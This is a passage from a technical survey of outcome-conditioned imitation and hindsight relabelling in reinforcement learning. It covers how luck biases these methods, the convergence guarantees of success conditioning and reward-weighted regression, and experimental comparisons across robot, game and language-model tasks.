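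*Q-learning Decision Transformer* takes a different route. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first run CQL and then rewrite the returns-to-go, working backwards through each trajectory:

Rₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ + max(Rₜ, V(sₜ))

If the rest of the trajectory went worse than the learned value V, the label uses V. This keeps a good action from getting a low label because poor actions followed it, which was the main aim. But if the trajectory went better than V, the label keeps the observed return, so the rule removes the effect of bad luck but not of good luck. Wang and colleagues list the method among those whose labels do not depend on chance, which the formula contradicts.

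The differences are easy to see in the gambling environment. The last column gives the average return of an agent conditioned on the safe option's label.

| Label | Small bet, won | Small bet, lost | Safe option | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed return | 1 | −6 | 1 | −0.17 |
| ESPER, one cluster per option | −2.5 | −2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Q-learning Decision Transformer | 1 | −6 | 1 | −0.17 |
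| Advantage, Q − V | −0.33 | −0.33 | 3.17 | 1 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 3.17 | −3.83 | 3.17 | −0.17 |

Wang and colleagues keep the observed return as the label but add a critic, a network that predicts the mean and standard deviation of the return for each action. Training penalises the policy based on the gap between its target and the critic's mean, divided by the standard deviation. With a target of 1, this favours the safe option, where the gap is 0. With an unrealistic target of 5, the formula as it stands would push the agent towards the big bet. That bet has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 10, so the target is one standard deviation above its mean. The safe option's mean is only 4 below the target, but its standard deviation is close to 0, so its penalty is very large. Wang and colleagues still report better results than with return conditioning alone, both on a gamble with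 random rewards and on standard benchmarks.

Choosing a realistic target is a separate problem. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) has the agent learn a target for each state, near the top of the returns in the data. Raising the target improved performance at first, but the most extreme setting could hurt it. Learning the target doesn't remove luck from it. A sixth of the runs in the gambling environment returned 5, so any target above roughly the 83rd percentile would again lead the agent to make the big bet.

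### Does this bring back the problem imitation avoided?

These labels require learned values, which people adopted outcome-conditioned imitation to avoid. If the values are wrong, the labels will be wrong too. Yamagata and colleagues saw this in a simulated walking task where the reward arrives only at the end. Decision Transformer scored 51.6, but relabelling with CQL's values cut this to 29.6 because CQL had overestimated most states. Making CQL much more conservative raised the score to 46.9. On a hopping task with the same kind of reward, CQL scored only 23.3, yet the relabelled agent scored 50.7, not far below Decision Transformer's 57.3. The max rule protected the agent there because the rule ignores values that are too low.

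Some averaging over chance is unavoidable, though, and ESPER and Dichotomy of Control also do it when they estimate a label's average return. But they fit their estimates to complete observed returns. Q-learning builds each estimate on other estimates, so errors can spread. The objection therefore applies mainly to labels from Q-learning.

### Advantage labels on real robots

The most prominent recent system of this kind also fits its values to complete returns. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method, RECAP, first trains a value function to predict how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. It uses this function to estimate the advantage of each recorded action, and reduces the estimate to a label of "positive" or "negative". The policy then trains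 on all the data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. At test time, the policy receives the "positive" label. The robot's new attempts, along with corrections from human operators, become data for the next round.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that Q-values would in principle be better than their value function, but they found the value function simple and highly reliable. They report that advantage labels clearly outperformed a more traditional way of improving the policy from the same kind of values.

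These results establish that the approach works at scale, but not that it removes luck. RECAP estimates an advantage by adding up the rewards over the next *N* steps, adding the value of the state the robot reached, and subtracting the value of the state where it started. The value function averages over luck after those *N* steps, but luck within them still counts. The gambling environment is the extreme case, because all its luck falls in a single step. If every run that beat the average of −2.17 counted as positive, the positive runs would be 50 big bets, 50 small bets and 100 safe choices. An agent asked for "positive" would then earn

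1/4 × (−5) + 1/4 × (−2.5) + 1/2 × 1 ≈ −1.4

With true advantages, only the safe option would be positive, and the agent would earn 1. Amin and colleagues cite a guarantee that such a policy improves on the one that collected the data, but the guarantee assumes the label depends on the true advantage. Over a few steps on a robot, luck usually matters far less than in a bet, so the error should be much smaller.

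Later papers build on RECAP. *DistAL* (2026) appends "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the robot's instruction and, like RECAP, sets the threshold so that 30% of the labels are positive. *ALIGN* (2026) trains a network to predict the advantage category directly instead of applying a threshold to a score. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) gives the policy values and future states predicted by a learned world model.

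*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) deals with luck differently. Its method also learns from recorded trajectories, but not by imitation. A model takes a trajectory and predicts how it would have gone if the agent had acted differently with the same luck. The agent then judges its action by the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. A small bet that won is no better than the safe option, which would also have paid 1, and one that lost is 7 worse. The average difference is −3.5, which is the true gap between the two options. The model has to infer the luck from the trajectory, and Kim and colleagues find this approach most useful where the effects of an action are easier to predict than the rest of the environment.

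## Imitating success on one fixed task: a guarantee that survives randomness

The methods in the previous section need learned clusters or values to remove the effect of luck from the labels. An agent with a single task and a fixed test of success needs neither. It attempts the task many times, discards the attempts that fail the test, and imitates the actions in the rest. Russo calls this success conditioning. Some of the successes the agent imitates will have been lucky, but Russo proved that a perfect learner never gets worse at the task, however random the environment is.

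The procedure is common. Robots practise a skill and train on the attempts that a success detector labels successful, and language models train on their own correct answers. The guarantee could therefore explain part of the method's practical success despite the failures described so far.

### How much one round improves the policy

Let V(s) be the chance that the behaviour policy β succeeds from state *s*, and let Q(s, a) be its chance of success if it takes action *a* first. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s). With "success" as the outcome, the imitation formula gives the new policy

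π₊(a | s) = β(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

Since Q = V + A, imitating success multiplies each action's probability by 1 + A/V. An action that succeeds 20% more often than average becomes 20% more likely.

Russo proved that three quantities are equal at every state:

- the relative advantage, which is the average of A(s, a) over the new policy's actions, divided by V(s);
- the policy change, which is the average of (π₊/β − 1)² over the old policy's actions, a measure known as the chi-squared (χ²) divergence;
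- the action-influence, which is the variance of Q(s, a) over the old policy's actions, divided by V(s)².

The proof starts from the formula above, which implies that π₊/β − 1 equals A/V. The policy change is therefore the average of A²/V² under the old policy. Advantages average to 0 under the old policy, so the average of A² is the variance of Q, and the policy change equals the action-influence. The average of A over the new policy's actions equals the average of (1 + A/V) × A, or A + A²/V, over the old policy's actions. The A term averages to 0, which leaves the average of A²/V. Dividing by V gives the average of A²/V², which equals the action-influence.

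A square is never negative, so using the new policy for one decision and then returning to the old one cannot lower the agent's success rate. The same argument applies in every state the agent might reach, so using the new policy for the next decision as well cannot lower it either. If the agent uses the new policy throughout, its success rate from each state s therefore rises, as a fraction of V(s), by at least the action-influence at s.

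For the task as a whole, the exact increase in success rate is the sum over states of the new policy's average number of visits times V(s) times the action-influence. The robot in the icy yard slips into a ditch half the time and climbs out in half of those cases. In the ditch, V is 0.5. Climbing always works and giving up never does, so the action-influence is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. The new policy still slips in half its runs, so the increase is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, which takes the success rate from 75% to 100%. The successful runs contain fewer slips than usual, but the imitator can't copy that because slipping isn't an action.

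The increase can also be tiny. In Russo's example with two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, V is 0.5 and the advantages are −0.005 and 0.005. A/V is −0.01 or 0.01, so the action-influence is 0.0001. One round raises the success rate by that fraction, from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always taking the better action would give 0.505, so the round closes only 1% of the gap.

This is because the update depends on the ratio between success rates, not their difference. If the two actions succeeded 0.5% and 1.5% of the time, the difference would still be one percentage point, but the better action would get a probability of 75% and one round would close half the gap. Success conditioning therefore learns fastest when successes are rare and some actions make them several times as likely, and more slowly when every action usually works.

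### A built-in limit on change

Russo also identified the optimisation problem that the update solves. Predicting a new policy's success rate is hard because it will visit states in different proportions from the old one. A common shortcut is to estimate the improvement as if the visits stayed the same:

L(π) = Σ d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

The sum is over states and actions, and d(s) is the old policy's average number of visits to *s* per episode. This estimate is reliable only for policies close to the old one, so trust-region methods maximise it subject to a limit on how far the policy may move. Success conditioning gives the exact solution when the limit is

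Σ d₊(s) × χ²(s) ≤ Σ d₊(s) × I(s)

Here χ²(s) is the policy change at *s*, I(s) is the action-influence, and d₊(s) is the average number of visits in successful episodes.

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. L is proportional to a weighted average of (π/β − 1) × A/V, and this average is at most the product of the root mean squares of the two factors. Under the limit, the first root mean square cannot exceed the second, so the average is largest when the two factors are equal, as they are for π₊.

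A χ² limit restricts how far a new policy can shift probability towards rare actions. Suppose the old policy takes an action once in 10,000 attempts. A χ² limit of 1 would let the new policy take it about 1% of the time. The same limit on the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the old would allow about 16%. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises dropping actions the old policy took. Success conditioning can drop an action entirely if that action never succeeds.

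Because the three quantities are equal, the size of the policy change could serve as a check on training. Measuring the new policy's success rate takes new attempts, but measuring the policy change takes only the two policies' action probabilities at states along recorded successes. Russo argues that a failure of success conditioning can therefore be detected, because the policy hardly changes.

But a lack of change doesn't show whether the policy could still improve, because a policy that always takes the same action has an action-influence of 0 whether that action is the best or the worst. Sampling noise also inflates the measured change. With 1,000 attempts at the example above, about 500 succeed, and the share of the better action among them will typically be off by about two percentage points. The measured policy change would then average about 0.002, or 20 times the true value. Russo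 leaves open how well the check works in realistic training.

### A good action that the agent rarely tries

The limit on change depends on the data and can be loose. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the behaviour policy neglects the good action. If the small probability in that example is 1% instead of 10%, the good action succeeds 99% of the time but the agent tries it only 1% of the time. The bad action succeeds 1% of the time, and the agent tries it 99% of the time.

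As before, the two actions produce equal numbers of successes, so after one round the agent takes each half the time. The good action then accounts for 99% of the successes in the next round's data.

| Round | Probability of the good action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1.98% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 98.02% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 98.99% |
| Best possible | 100% | 99% |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this example to prove that imitation can fall far short of the optimum, and after one round the agent is 49 percentage points below it. Reducing the small probability further brings the environment closer to deterministic, but the success rate after the first round is still 50%. However, that round multiplies the starting policy's success rate by 25. The action-influence is about 24, so Russo's formula predicts exactly this increase.

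The relevant comparison depends on whether the agent can collect more data. With a fixed dataset, the agent gets only one round, whereas a method that estimates the two success rates would choose the good action every time. If the agent can collect more data, one more round is enough to get within a percentage point of the best possible result.

### Whether repetition reaches the best policy

With only one task, the agent pursues the same aim in every round, so the guarantee applies each time. A success rate that never falls could still level off below that of the best policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that the policies converge in value to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes takes.

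The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, exact updates, and an initial policy with some chance of success from every state. After *k* rounds, the weight of an action is its initial probability multiplied by its Q-values from all *k* rounds. These Q-values never fall and cannot exceed the best possible values, so they converge. From then on, any action whose Q-value is below the highest in its state keeps losing probability relative to the best one. In the limit, the agent takes only the best available actions in each state, as the Bellman equation requires.

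The restriction follows from the same product. An action that starts with probability 0 stays at 0, even if it is the best one. There are also no successes to imitate from states where the first policy never succeeds. Hindsight relabelling with many goals was designed for this situation, so an agent trained on one fixed task gains the guarantee but loses that help with exploration.

For tasks with a single decision, Brun and Sun give a bound on the number of rounds. Let D be the initial probability of the best action and E the ratio of its success rate to the second-best action's. The agent is within ε of the best success rate after at most

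log((1 − D) / (Dε)) / log E

rounds. In the example with a rarely tried good action, this gives three rounds for a gap of 0.001, which is also the number it takes. With success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, closing 99% of the initial gap takes 265 rounds, and the bound gives 496. The first round's 1% was therefore typical of how slowly this agent learns. (A second bound, log(1/D) / ε, does not depend on E and is better when the two actions are almost equally good.)

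For longer tasks with a discount factor γ below 1, Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best value is at most proportional to 1/εᵖ, where the exponent *p* depends on the task. This bound can be enormous. Suppose γ is 0.98, values lie between 0 and 1, and in the worst state the best action has a value of 0.5 under the first policy. Then *p* ≈ 664, and the bound for getting within 0.1 of the best value is more than 10⁶⁶⁰ rounds. The bound is a poor guide to training time in practice, and Brun and Sun note that typical tasks may converge much faster. Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, needs a number of rounds proportional only to log(1/ε), but it requires a model of the environment or separate estimates of the Q-values.

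Brun and Sun suggest that slow convergence can be an advantage because the agent's behaviour doesn't change abruptly. Exact updates also keep some probability on every action that can succeed, so the agent goes on collecting data about all of them.

With a finite number of attempts, this last property can fail. In the example with a rarely tried good action, there is a 37% chance that none of the successes in 100 attempts involves that action. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is about one in 20,000. If none does, a learner that copies the observed frequencies would give the action a probability of 0 and never try it again. Russo raises the same concern, noting that nothing in the method forces the agent to explore.

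### An older method with the same update

Russo left the convergence of repeated success conditioning to future work, but an earlier result already covered much of it. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) studied a method that goes back to Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton (1997) and Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal (2007). Reward-weighted regression trains the policy to predict the actions in all the trajectories, weighting each action by the return that followed. If returns are 0 or 1, a failed trajectory has a weight of 0, which is the same as discarding it.

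For any positive returns, the exact update is π₊ = β × Q/V, where Q and V are now expected returns. Štrupl and colleagues proved that repeating this update leads to an optimal policy. Their main theorem assumes that every reward is positive and that the first policy tries every action, but it also covers continuous states and actions. For finite problems, they proved that the remaining error eventually shrinks at least geometrically. They did not establish how many rounds pass before this begins, but Brun and Sun added bounds that hold from the first round.

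Štrupl and colleagues illustrated the theorem on a grid of four rooms, starting from 100 random policies and computing the Q-values almost exactly. The policies converged smoothly to the optimum. Moves on this grid are deterministic, so the proof, not this experiment, supports the theorem in stochastic environments.

Rewards must be positive, so users often have to transform them first. In the theorem's setting, adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it can slow learning because it shrinks the relative differences between returns. Adding 100 to returns of 1 and 2, for example, reduces the difference between them from a factor of 2 to about 1%. An exponential transformation keeps the differences large, but Štrupl and colleagues point out that nonlinear transformations of rewards can change which policy is best. For example, a bet that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability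 is worth 1.5 on average, less than a certain 2. After exponentiation, the bet averages about 10.5 and the certain payment is worth about 7.4, so the agent would learn to bet. Exponentiating the Q-values avoids this problem because they are already averaged over luck.

### When the guarantee no longer applies

The theorems cover an agent that pursues one success criterion, trains on it and has no other objective. Training on many goals breaks the first condition and loses the guarantee, because the averaging step can worsen the policy more than the reweighting step improves it. Always pursuing the same outcome, as Eysenbach and colleagues suggest, restores the guarantee, but each additional goal then needs its own data.

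Conditioning on an exact return keeps a guarantee, but often for the wrong quantity. In the earlier choice between a 1% chance of receiving 1 and a certain 0.99, if "success" means a return of exactly 1, an agent that starts by choosing at random doubles its success rate from 0.5% to 1% in one round. Its average return falls from 0.5 to 0.01, because 0.99 counts as a failure. In upside-down RL, the commands also change from round to round, so a policy that gets better at one command may be worse at the next.

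Russo describes a way to define success that preserves the guarantee for average returns. The method rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return, so an action's success rate equals its average rescaled return. In the gambling environment, one round of this raises the average payoff from −2.17 to −1.69, and after 19 rounds the agent takes the safe option 99% of the time.

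A more common choice is to count every return above some threshold as a success. This can speed up learning or make the policy worse, depending on the threshold. Russo proved that, for a single decision, the improvement in average return from any substitute criterion is the improvement from the faithful labels multiplied by

√(Ĩ / I) × correlation(A, Ã)

Here I and A are the action-influence and advantage under the faithful labels, and Ĩ and Ã are those under the substitute. A sharper criterion increases the first factor. The second measures whether the criterion favours actions with high average returns, and it can be negative.

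He illustrates the trade-off with 100 slot-machine arms, which the agent starts by pulling equally often. One arm is reliable: its rewards average 0.9 and are usually close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, with most rewards close to 0 or 1. The table below simplifies this by giving all 99 the same distribution, taken from the middle of the range Russo uses.

| What counts as success | Reliable arm succeeds | Other arms succeed | Reliable arm's probability after one round | Average reward |
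|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.95 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

Of these thresholds, 0.8 works best because the reliable arm nearly always passes it and the others usually fail. Repeated training would bring the reliable arm to 99% in 9 rounds, compared with 16 for the faithful labels. The erratic arms produce rewards above 0.99 more often than the reliable arm does, so a threshold of 0.99 selects for volatility, and further rounds would almost eliminate the best arm. In this version the harm begins at a threshold of about 0.97. Finding that point requires knowing how each arm's rewards vary, which the agent usually doesn't know in advance.

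### Why text generation is a favourable case

When a language model writes an answer, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The environment appends the token, so transitions are deterministic. Developers often sample many answers to a question, keep those that pass a check, and fine-tune the model on them. This is called "rejection sampling", and Russo treats it as success conditioning.

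If a given answer always passes or always fails the check, a perfect learner would need only one round. Each token's probability is multiplied by V(next state) / V(current state). Over a complete answer these factors cancel, leaving V(final state) / V(question). V(final state) is 1 for an answer that passes and 0 for one that fails, so every failing answer gets probability 0. If the original model passed on a question 1% of the time, the new one would pass every time. In a stochastic environment the factors don't cancel, because the next state can be better or worse than the action's average.

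Real models don't improve this much, because a perfect learner would have to know how likely every unfinished answer is to end up passing. The difficulty therefore lies in fitting the policy and not in luck. Russo proved that the trained policy's success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most

√(MΔ / 2)

Δ is the amount by which the policy's average prediction loss on a successful trajectory exceeds that of π₊. M is the largest value, over all states, of π₊'s average number of visits to the state divided by the average number in a successful training trajectory. M is 1 for text, but it can be large in a stochastic environment, where π₊ may often reach unlucky states that successful trajectories seldom include, so there is little data on how to act in them.

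Even then, to guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of π₊'s, Δ must be no more than 0.02 for a whole answer, which is an average excess loss of 0.00004 per token for a 500-token answer. An imperfect network also learns more from questions it already answers well, because training gives more weight to states with high values, as Štrupl and colleagues note for reward-weighted regression. A question the model gets right 90% of the time contributes nine times as many examples as one it gets right 10% of the time, unless the developers limit the number per question.

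The outcome depends on chance again if the model uses a search engine, talks to a person or faces an inconsistent judge. The guarantee of improvement still applies, but one round of perfect imitation no longer ensures success. A reliable check can also accept a lucky guess. Imitating a correct guess on a multiple-choice question is the right policy for that question, but it teaches the model little about how to answer others.

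Fine-tuning on successes is also closely related to REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes the actions in each trajectory more probable in proportion to its return. If θ stands for the network's weights and R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, REINFORCE follows the gradient

∇ρ(θ) = E[ R × Σ ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where ρ is the success rate and the sum runs over the trajectory's actions. Failures contribute nothing, because R is 0. The gradient for imitating successes is the average of the same sum over successful trajectories only. At the start of training, before the policy has moved away from the one that produced the data, this equals ∇ρ / ρ. The first imitation step therefore points in the same direction as a REINFORCE step, but for a model that succeeds 1% of the time it is 100 times as large at the same learning rate.

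The two methods then diverge. REINFORCE collects new attempts after each step, so it keeps following the gradient of the current policy's success rate. Imitation keeps training on the same successes until the policy matches π₊, where the imitation gradient is 0. After that, the policy improves only if the agent collects a new batch.

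## What experiments show about performance in practice

HER, GCSL, upside-down RL and Decision Transformer train on many goals or returns, so in stochastic environments they lack the guarantee that success conditioning has. They still work well on many tasks.

Hindsight relabelling may work despite lacking a guarantee for several reasons. It may give the agent more to learn from. Supervised learning may be stable enough to make up for a flawed objective. The tasks may have too little randomness for the flaw to matter, or the agent may see what each action led to and correct for bad luck as it goes. There is good evidence for the extra learning signal, mixed evidence for stability and low randomness, and almost none for the correction of bad luck.

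### Results from 2017 to 2021

With relabelling, Andrychowicz and colleagues' agent learned three simulated robot-arm tasks that the same algorithm failed to learn without it. When they ran a pick-and-place policy from the simulator on a physical robot with no further training, it succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts, because it had trained on exact box positions and the camera's estimates were inexact. After retraining with noise in the observations, it succeeded in all 5. Five attempts is a very small sample, and errors in the robot's observations are different from randomness in the outcomes of its actions.

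Chen and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on nine standard datasets of simulated walking and hopping robots. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL. However, they found that imitating only the best tenth of the trajectories, without return labels, often did about as well. Emmons and colleagues then replaced the transformer with a small feedforward network and averaged about 72, which suggests that the transformer contributed little to the result. The choice of label mattered more, as did the network's size and regularisation (techniques that stop a network from fitting its data too closely). The physics in these simulations is deterministic, so the scores don't measure how well the method handles luck. On tasks that Paster and colleagues designed so that outcomes depended on luck, Decision Transformer did worse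 than ESPER.

Srivastava and colleagues compared upside-down RL with standard methods on four tasks, including a stochastic one. They tuned every method and ran each 20 times.

| Task | Result for upside-down RL |
|---|---|
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | Solved the task; about level with DQN, behind A2C |
| TakeCover (dodging fireballs in the game Doom) | Well ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimmer (a simulated swimming robot) | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
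| Inverted double pendulum | Much slower than TRPO, PPO and DDPG; some runs never solved it |

A2C, PPO, DDPG, DQN and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Upside-down RL's lead in TakeCover is surprising, because fireballs arrive unpredictably and some long survivals must be partly luck. Both rival methods often reached a high score and then dropped at the next evaluation, so part of the lead came from their instability. The comparison doesn't measure how far upside-down RL was from the best possible play.

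### More to learn from each attempt

In 2025, Lei and colleagues tested what relabelling contributes by switching it off in two methods that learn Q-values for continuous actions, DDPG and soft actor-critic (SAC). The table gives success rates in per cent over five runs, with their own method, GCHR, in the last column.

| Task | DDPG | DDPG with HER | SAC | SAC with HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
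| Arm reaches a point | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Arm picks up an object | 3.8 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 35.4 |
| Arm pushes an object | 7.0 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 60.5 |
| Hand reaches a pose | 0 | 23.4 | 0 | 17.6 | 75.5 |

Relabelling made no difference to reaching, presumably because an arm that moves at random often comes near its target anyway. It helped the hand most, which never succeeded without it. The scores for pushing are far below the near-perfect ones from 2017, probably because Lei and colleagues were testing how much an agent learns from limited experience.

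GCHR adds two terms to SAC with HER. The first imitates the relabelled actions, and the second pulls the policy for a goal towards the average of what the agent would do for goals that the same trajectory visited. The second term closely resembles the averaging step that can ruin repeated imitation, yet it helped more than the imitation term did. This is probably because GCHR also uses Q-values to rank the actions, so the average only has to supply actions worth trying.

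Ma and colleagues switched relabelling off for agents that learn from fixed datasets. All four methods they compared with GoFAR performed much worse, especially GCSL and a weighted version of it, which had worked best when every example was relabelled. GoFAR performed equally well with and without relabelled goals. Agents with sparse rewards clearly need an additional source of signal, but it doesn't have to be relabelling.

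The amount of learning signal depends on what the agent happens to do early in training. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, measured the share of random episodes that change whatever the goal describes, such as the position of a puck. GCSL's final success rate seemed to have a ceiling that rose in line with this share, though HER could exceed it. Zhang and Stadie suspect that GCSL starts by copying random behaviour, so a robot that rarely touches the puck mostly learns to leave it alone. This explanation is plausible and fits Manela and Biess's example of a footballer who misses the ball, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of tasks that also differ in other ways.

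The relabelled goals also need to be useful. In *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) tested this on planning problems with deterministic actions, which rules out luck. Suppose an agent is told to build a tower of particular blocks and builds only part of it. Ordinary HER would use the position of every block as the substitute goal. One alternative they tested keeps only the parts of the original goal that the agent achieved, and another also accepts a similar tower made of other blocks. With either alternative, the agent learned general policies on large problems, because the substitute goals progressed naturally from small towers to bigger ones.

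If extra signal matters most, learning about every goal should work better than learning about one substitute goal. Matthews and colleagues tried this in 2026 with a method called LEO. Its network outputs Q-values for all goals at once, so every transition can update all of them. This reduced training speed by only about a third, whereas copying each transition for each of 512 goals would have made training 264 times slower than LEO.

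One set of experiments compared hindsight experience replay (HER) with another method, LEO, on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode and shows the agent only part of it. The goals include collecting wood, crafting a pickaxe and reaching a given dungeon level. In a simpler version with 136 goals, HER did better than LEO. In the full game with 512 goals, HER did only slightly better than the same learner without relabelling, while LEO did much better than that learner.

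LEO was often worse at the easy goals, probably because its network has to divide its capacity among all the goals. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained a second, ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it. The ordinary network alone never achieved the goal of holding one piece of coal. When the two were trained together, LEO first learned a clumsy way to get coal, and the second network learned from these successes and became much better at it than LEO. The combination did best on both versions of the game. On a large maze for a simulated four-legged robot, however, LEO and HER performed about equally.

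LEO may outperform HER both because it gets more signal and because it avoids HER's bias towards lucky transitions. It avoids this bias by using each transition for every goal, whether or not the transition helped reach that goal. Craftax is unpredictable enough for the bias to matter, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### Whether supervised training is the advantage

If relabelling succeeded mainly because supervised learning is stable, imitation should perform at least as well as HER. Zhang and Stadie compared the two on five tasks from Ghosh and colleagues' paper, using the same network design and five runs per method. They set stricter tolerances for success because they found the original ones too loose. Their own method, hindsight divergence minimisation (HDM), adds imitation to HER but copies only actions that, according to the Q-values, bring the agent sufficiently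 closer to the goal.

| Task | GCSL | HER | HER, imitating every action | HDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating four rooms | 78% | 86% | 83% | 96% |
| Moon landing | 50% | 51% | 35% | 58% |
| Pushing a puck | 45% | 55% | 53% | 66% |
| Opening a door | 19% | 84% | 76% | 89% |
| Turning a valve | 17% | 20% | 17% | 28% |

HER averages 59% and GCSL 42%, though most of that gap comes from the door task. On the moon landing and valve tasks, their scores are too close to separate with five runs. The comparison between the last two columns is more informative. Copying every relabelled action made HER worse on all five tasks, while copying selected actions made it better. Zhang and Stadie argue that a recorded action is certain to be a good way to reach the next state, but often a poor way to reach a later one. Imitation therefore seems useful only if something else selects the actions worth imitating.

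Results on fixed datasets are less one-sided. Ma and colleagues scored agents by discounted return, which rewards reaching the goal quickly and staying there. DDPG with HER beat GCSL at reaching, 29.8 to 20.9, and at picking up an object, 16.8 to 8.9. GCSL scored slightly higher on pushing, sliding and reaching with a hand, but by less than the variation between runs.

Another of Zhang and Stadie's experiments shows that value learning does have a stability problem. They trained HER with two reward schemes, one giving −1 until the goal and 0 at it, the other giving 0 and 1. On a task where a robot hand rotates a block, the agent learned with rewards of −1 and 0 but learned nothing with 0 and 1. Random behaviour nearly always moves the block, so a lack of varied experience cannot explain the failure. They think the cause is a large offset that the network has to learn. If the episode continues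 after the agent reaches the goal, the second scheme adds 1 / (1 − γ) to every Q-value, which is 100 for their γ of 0.99, without changing which action is best. HER still learned the five tasks in the table with rewards of 0 and 1. Its success rate on the moon landing was 39% instead of 51%, but on the other four tasks the two schemes differed by three percentage points or less.

The best evidence for supervised learning comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who modified their tasks so that all the reward arrived at the last step. Methods that pass values back one step at a time struggle with this, and most of the standard ones became unstable or very slow, or failed outright. A2C with a 20-step lookahead could still land the spacecraft, but only with a few of the settings they tried. Upside-down RL kept much of its performance and improved on the double pendulum task. A return label covers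 the rest of the episode, so the label for an early action is the same whether the reward arrives in pieces or all at the end.

Even so, upside-down RL was unstable when Srivastava and colleagues simply appended the command to the observation. Results varied so much that they struggled to find good settings, and they had to use networks in which the command multiplies other signals, which makes it likely to affect the output. The trained agents then followed their commands. For one LunarLander agent, the correlation between requested and achieved returns was about 0.98, even though late training had concentrated on high returns.

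Imitation can also keep an agent stuck in a bad policy. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* describes an agent that received ten training updates towards always moving right before it began to learn for itself. GCSL never recovered, because relabelling turned each trip to the right into a good example of how to reach a goal on the right. Q-learning with HER also got stuck, so the problem is not limited to imitation. The paper's own method, GCSL-NF, also trains on the failure to reach the original goal, and it recovered almost completely. In a navigation task with an obstacle, training on both relabelled successes and failures worked best, while training only on successes left the agent stuck and training only on failures was slow.

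### Raising the noise

If relabelling works because most tasks involve little randomness, adding randomness should make it fail. Several studies have increased the noise incrementally, and their results suggest that this prediction is right but are hard to interpret.

Ma and colleagues used the task of reaching a point with a robot arm, which GCSL, DDPG with HER and the other relabelling methods could all do without noise. They added random noise to the arm's commands, which run from −1 to 1, and collected a new dataset at each noise level. With a standard deviation of 0.5, GoFAR was unaffected and every relabelling method got worse, DDPG most sharply. The gap widened at 1.0, but at 1.5 GoFAR lost about as much performance as the others. One would expect the relabelling methods to do worse than GoFAR if relabelling turns lucky outcomes into false successes, but GoFAR also learns its values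 and its policy differently from the other methods, and any of these differences could have protected it.

Ma and colleagues also tested the methods on a real three-fingered robot that had to turn a valve, after training them on 400,000 transitions of random behaviour. GoFAR got within 10 degrees of the target on average, while most relabelling methods did not learn to turn the valve at all. Ma and colleagues expected such a result because real motors are imprecise and parts wear out. But the same methods had mostly scored zero on the simulated version of the task, which had none of those hardware problems. The real robot therefore adds little evidence that chance caused the failures.

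Lei and colleagues got a different result for GoFAR. They added noise to the commands of an arm that pushes an object, and GCHR was the most robust method at the noise levels they tried. The methods that rely on imitation alone, among which they count GoFAR, were very sensitive to noise. The two studies do not contradict each other directly, because Lei and colleagues had rewritten GoFAR to collect its own data and used a harder task. Still, the robustness that Ma and colleagues found may not extend beyond their setting.

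*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* tests sensor noise and action noise separately on a robot that navigates by 64 laser distance readings. In one series the experimenters added random errors to every reading, and in the other they replaced the chosen action with a random one 2.5%, 5% or 7.5% of the time. Random actions did more harm than sensor errors at the same nominal level. GCSL and its weighted version failed as the noise increased. GCSL-NF declined more gradually, but at 7.5% it hardly improved with training either.

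Part of this failure came from the test for giving a reward, not from mistaking luck for skill. Weighted GCSL gives a reward when the readings are within 0.1 of the goal's readings. At the lowest level of sensor noise, the errors alone add up to a distance of about 0.025 × √64 = 0.2, so even a robot in exactly the right place usually appears to have missed. The share of examples with a reward fell from about 64% to 3%. The collapse under random actions is also larger than we would expect from the earlier two-state example, in which a misfire rate of 5% causes a loss of 4.5 percentage points, although errors can accumulate over a longer route.

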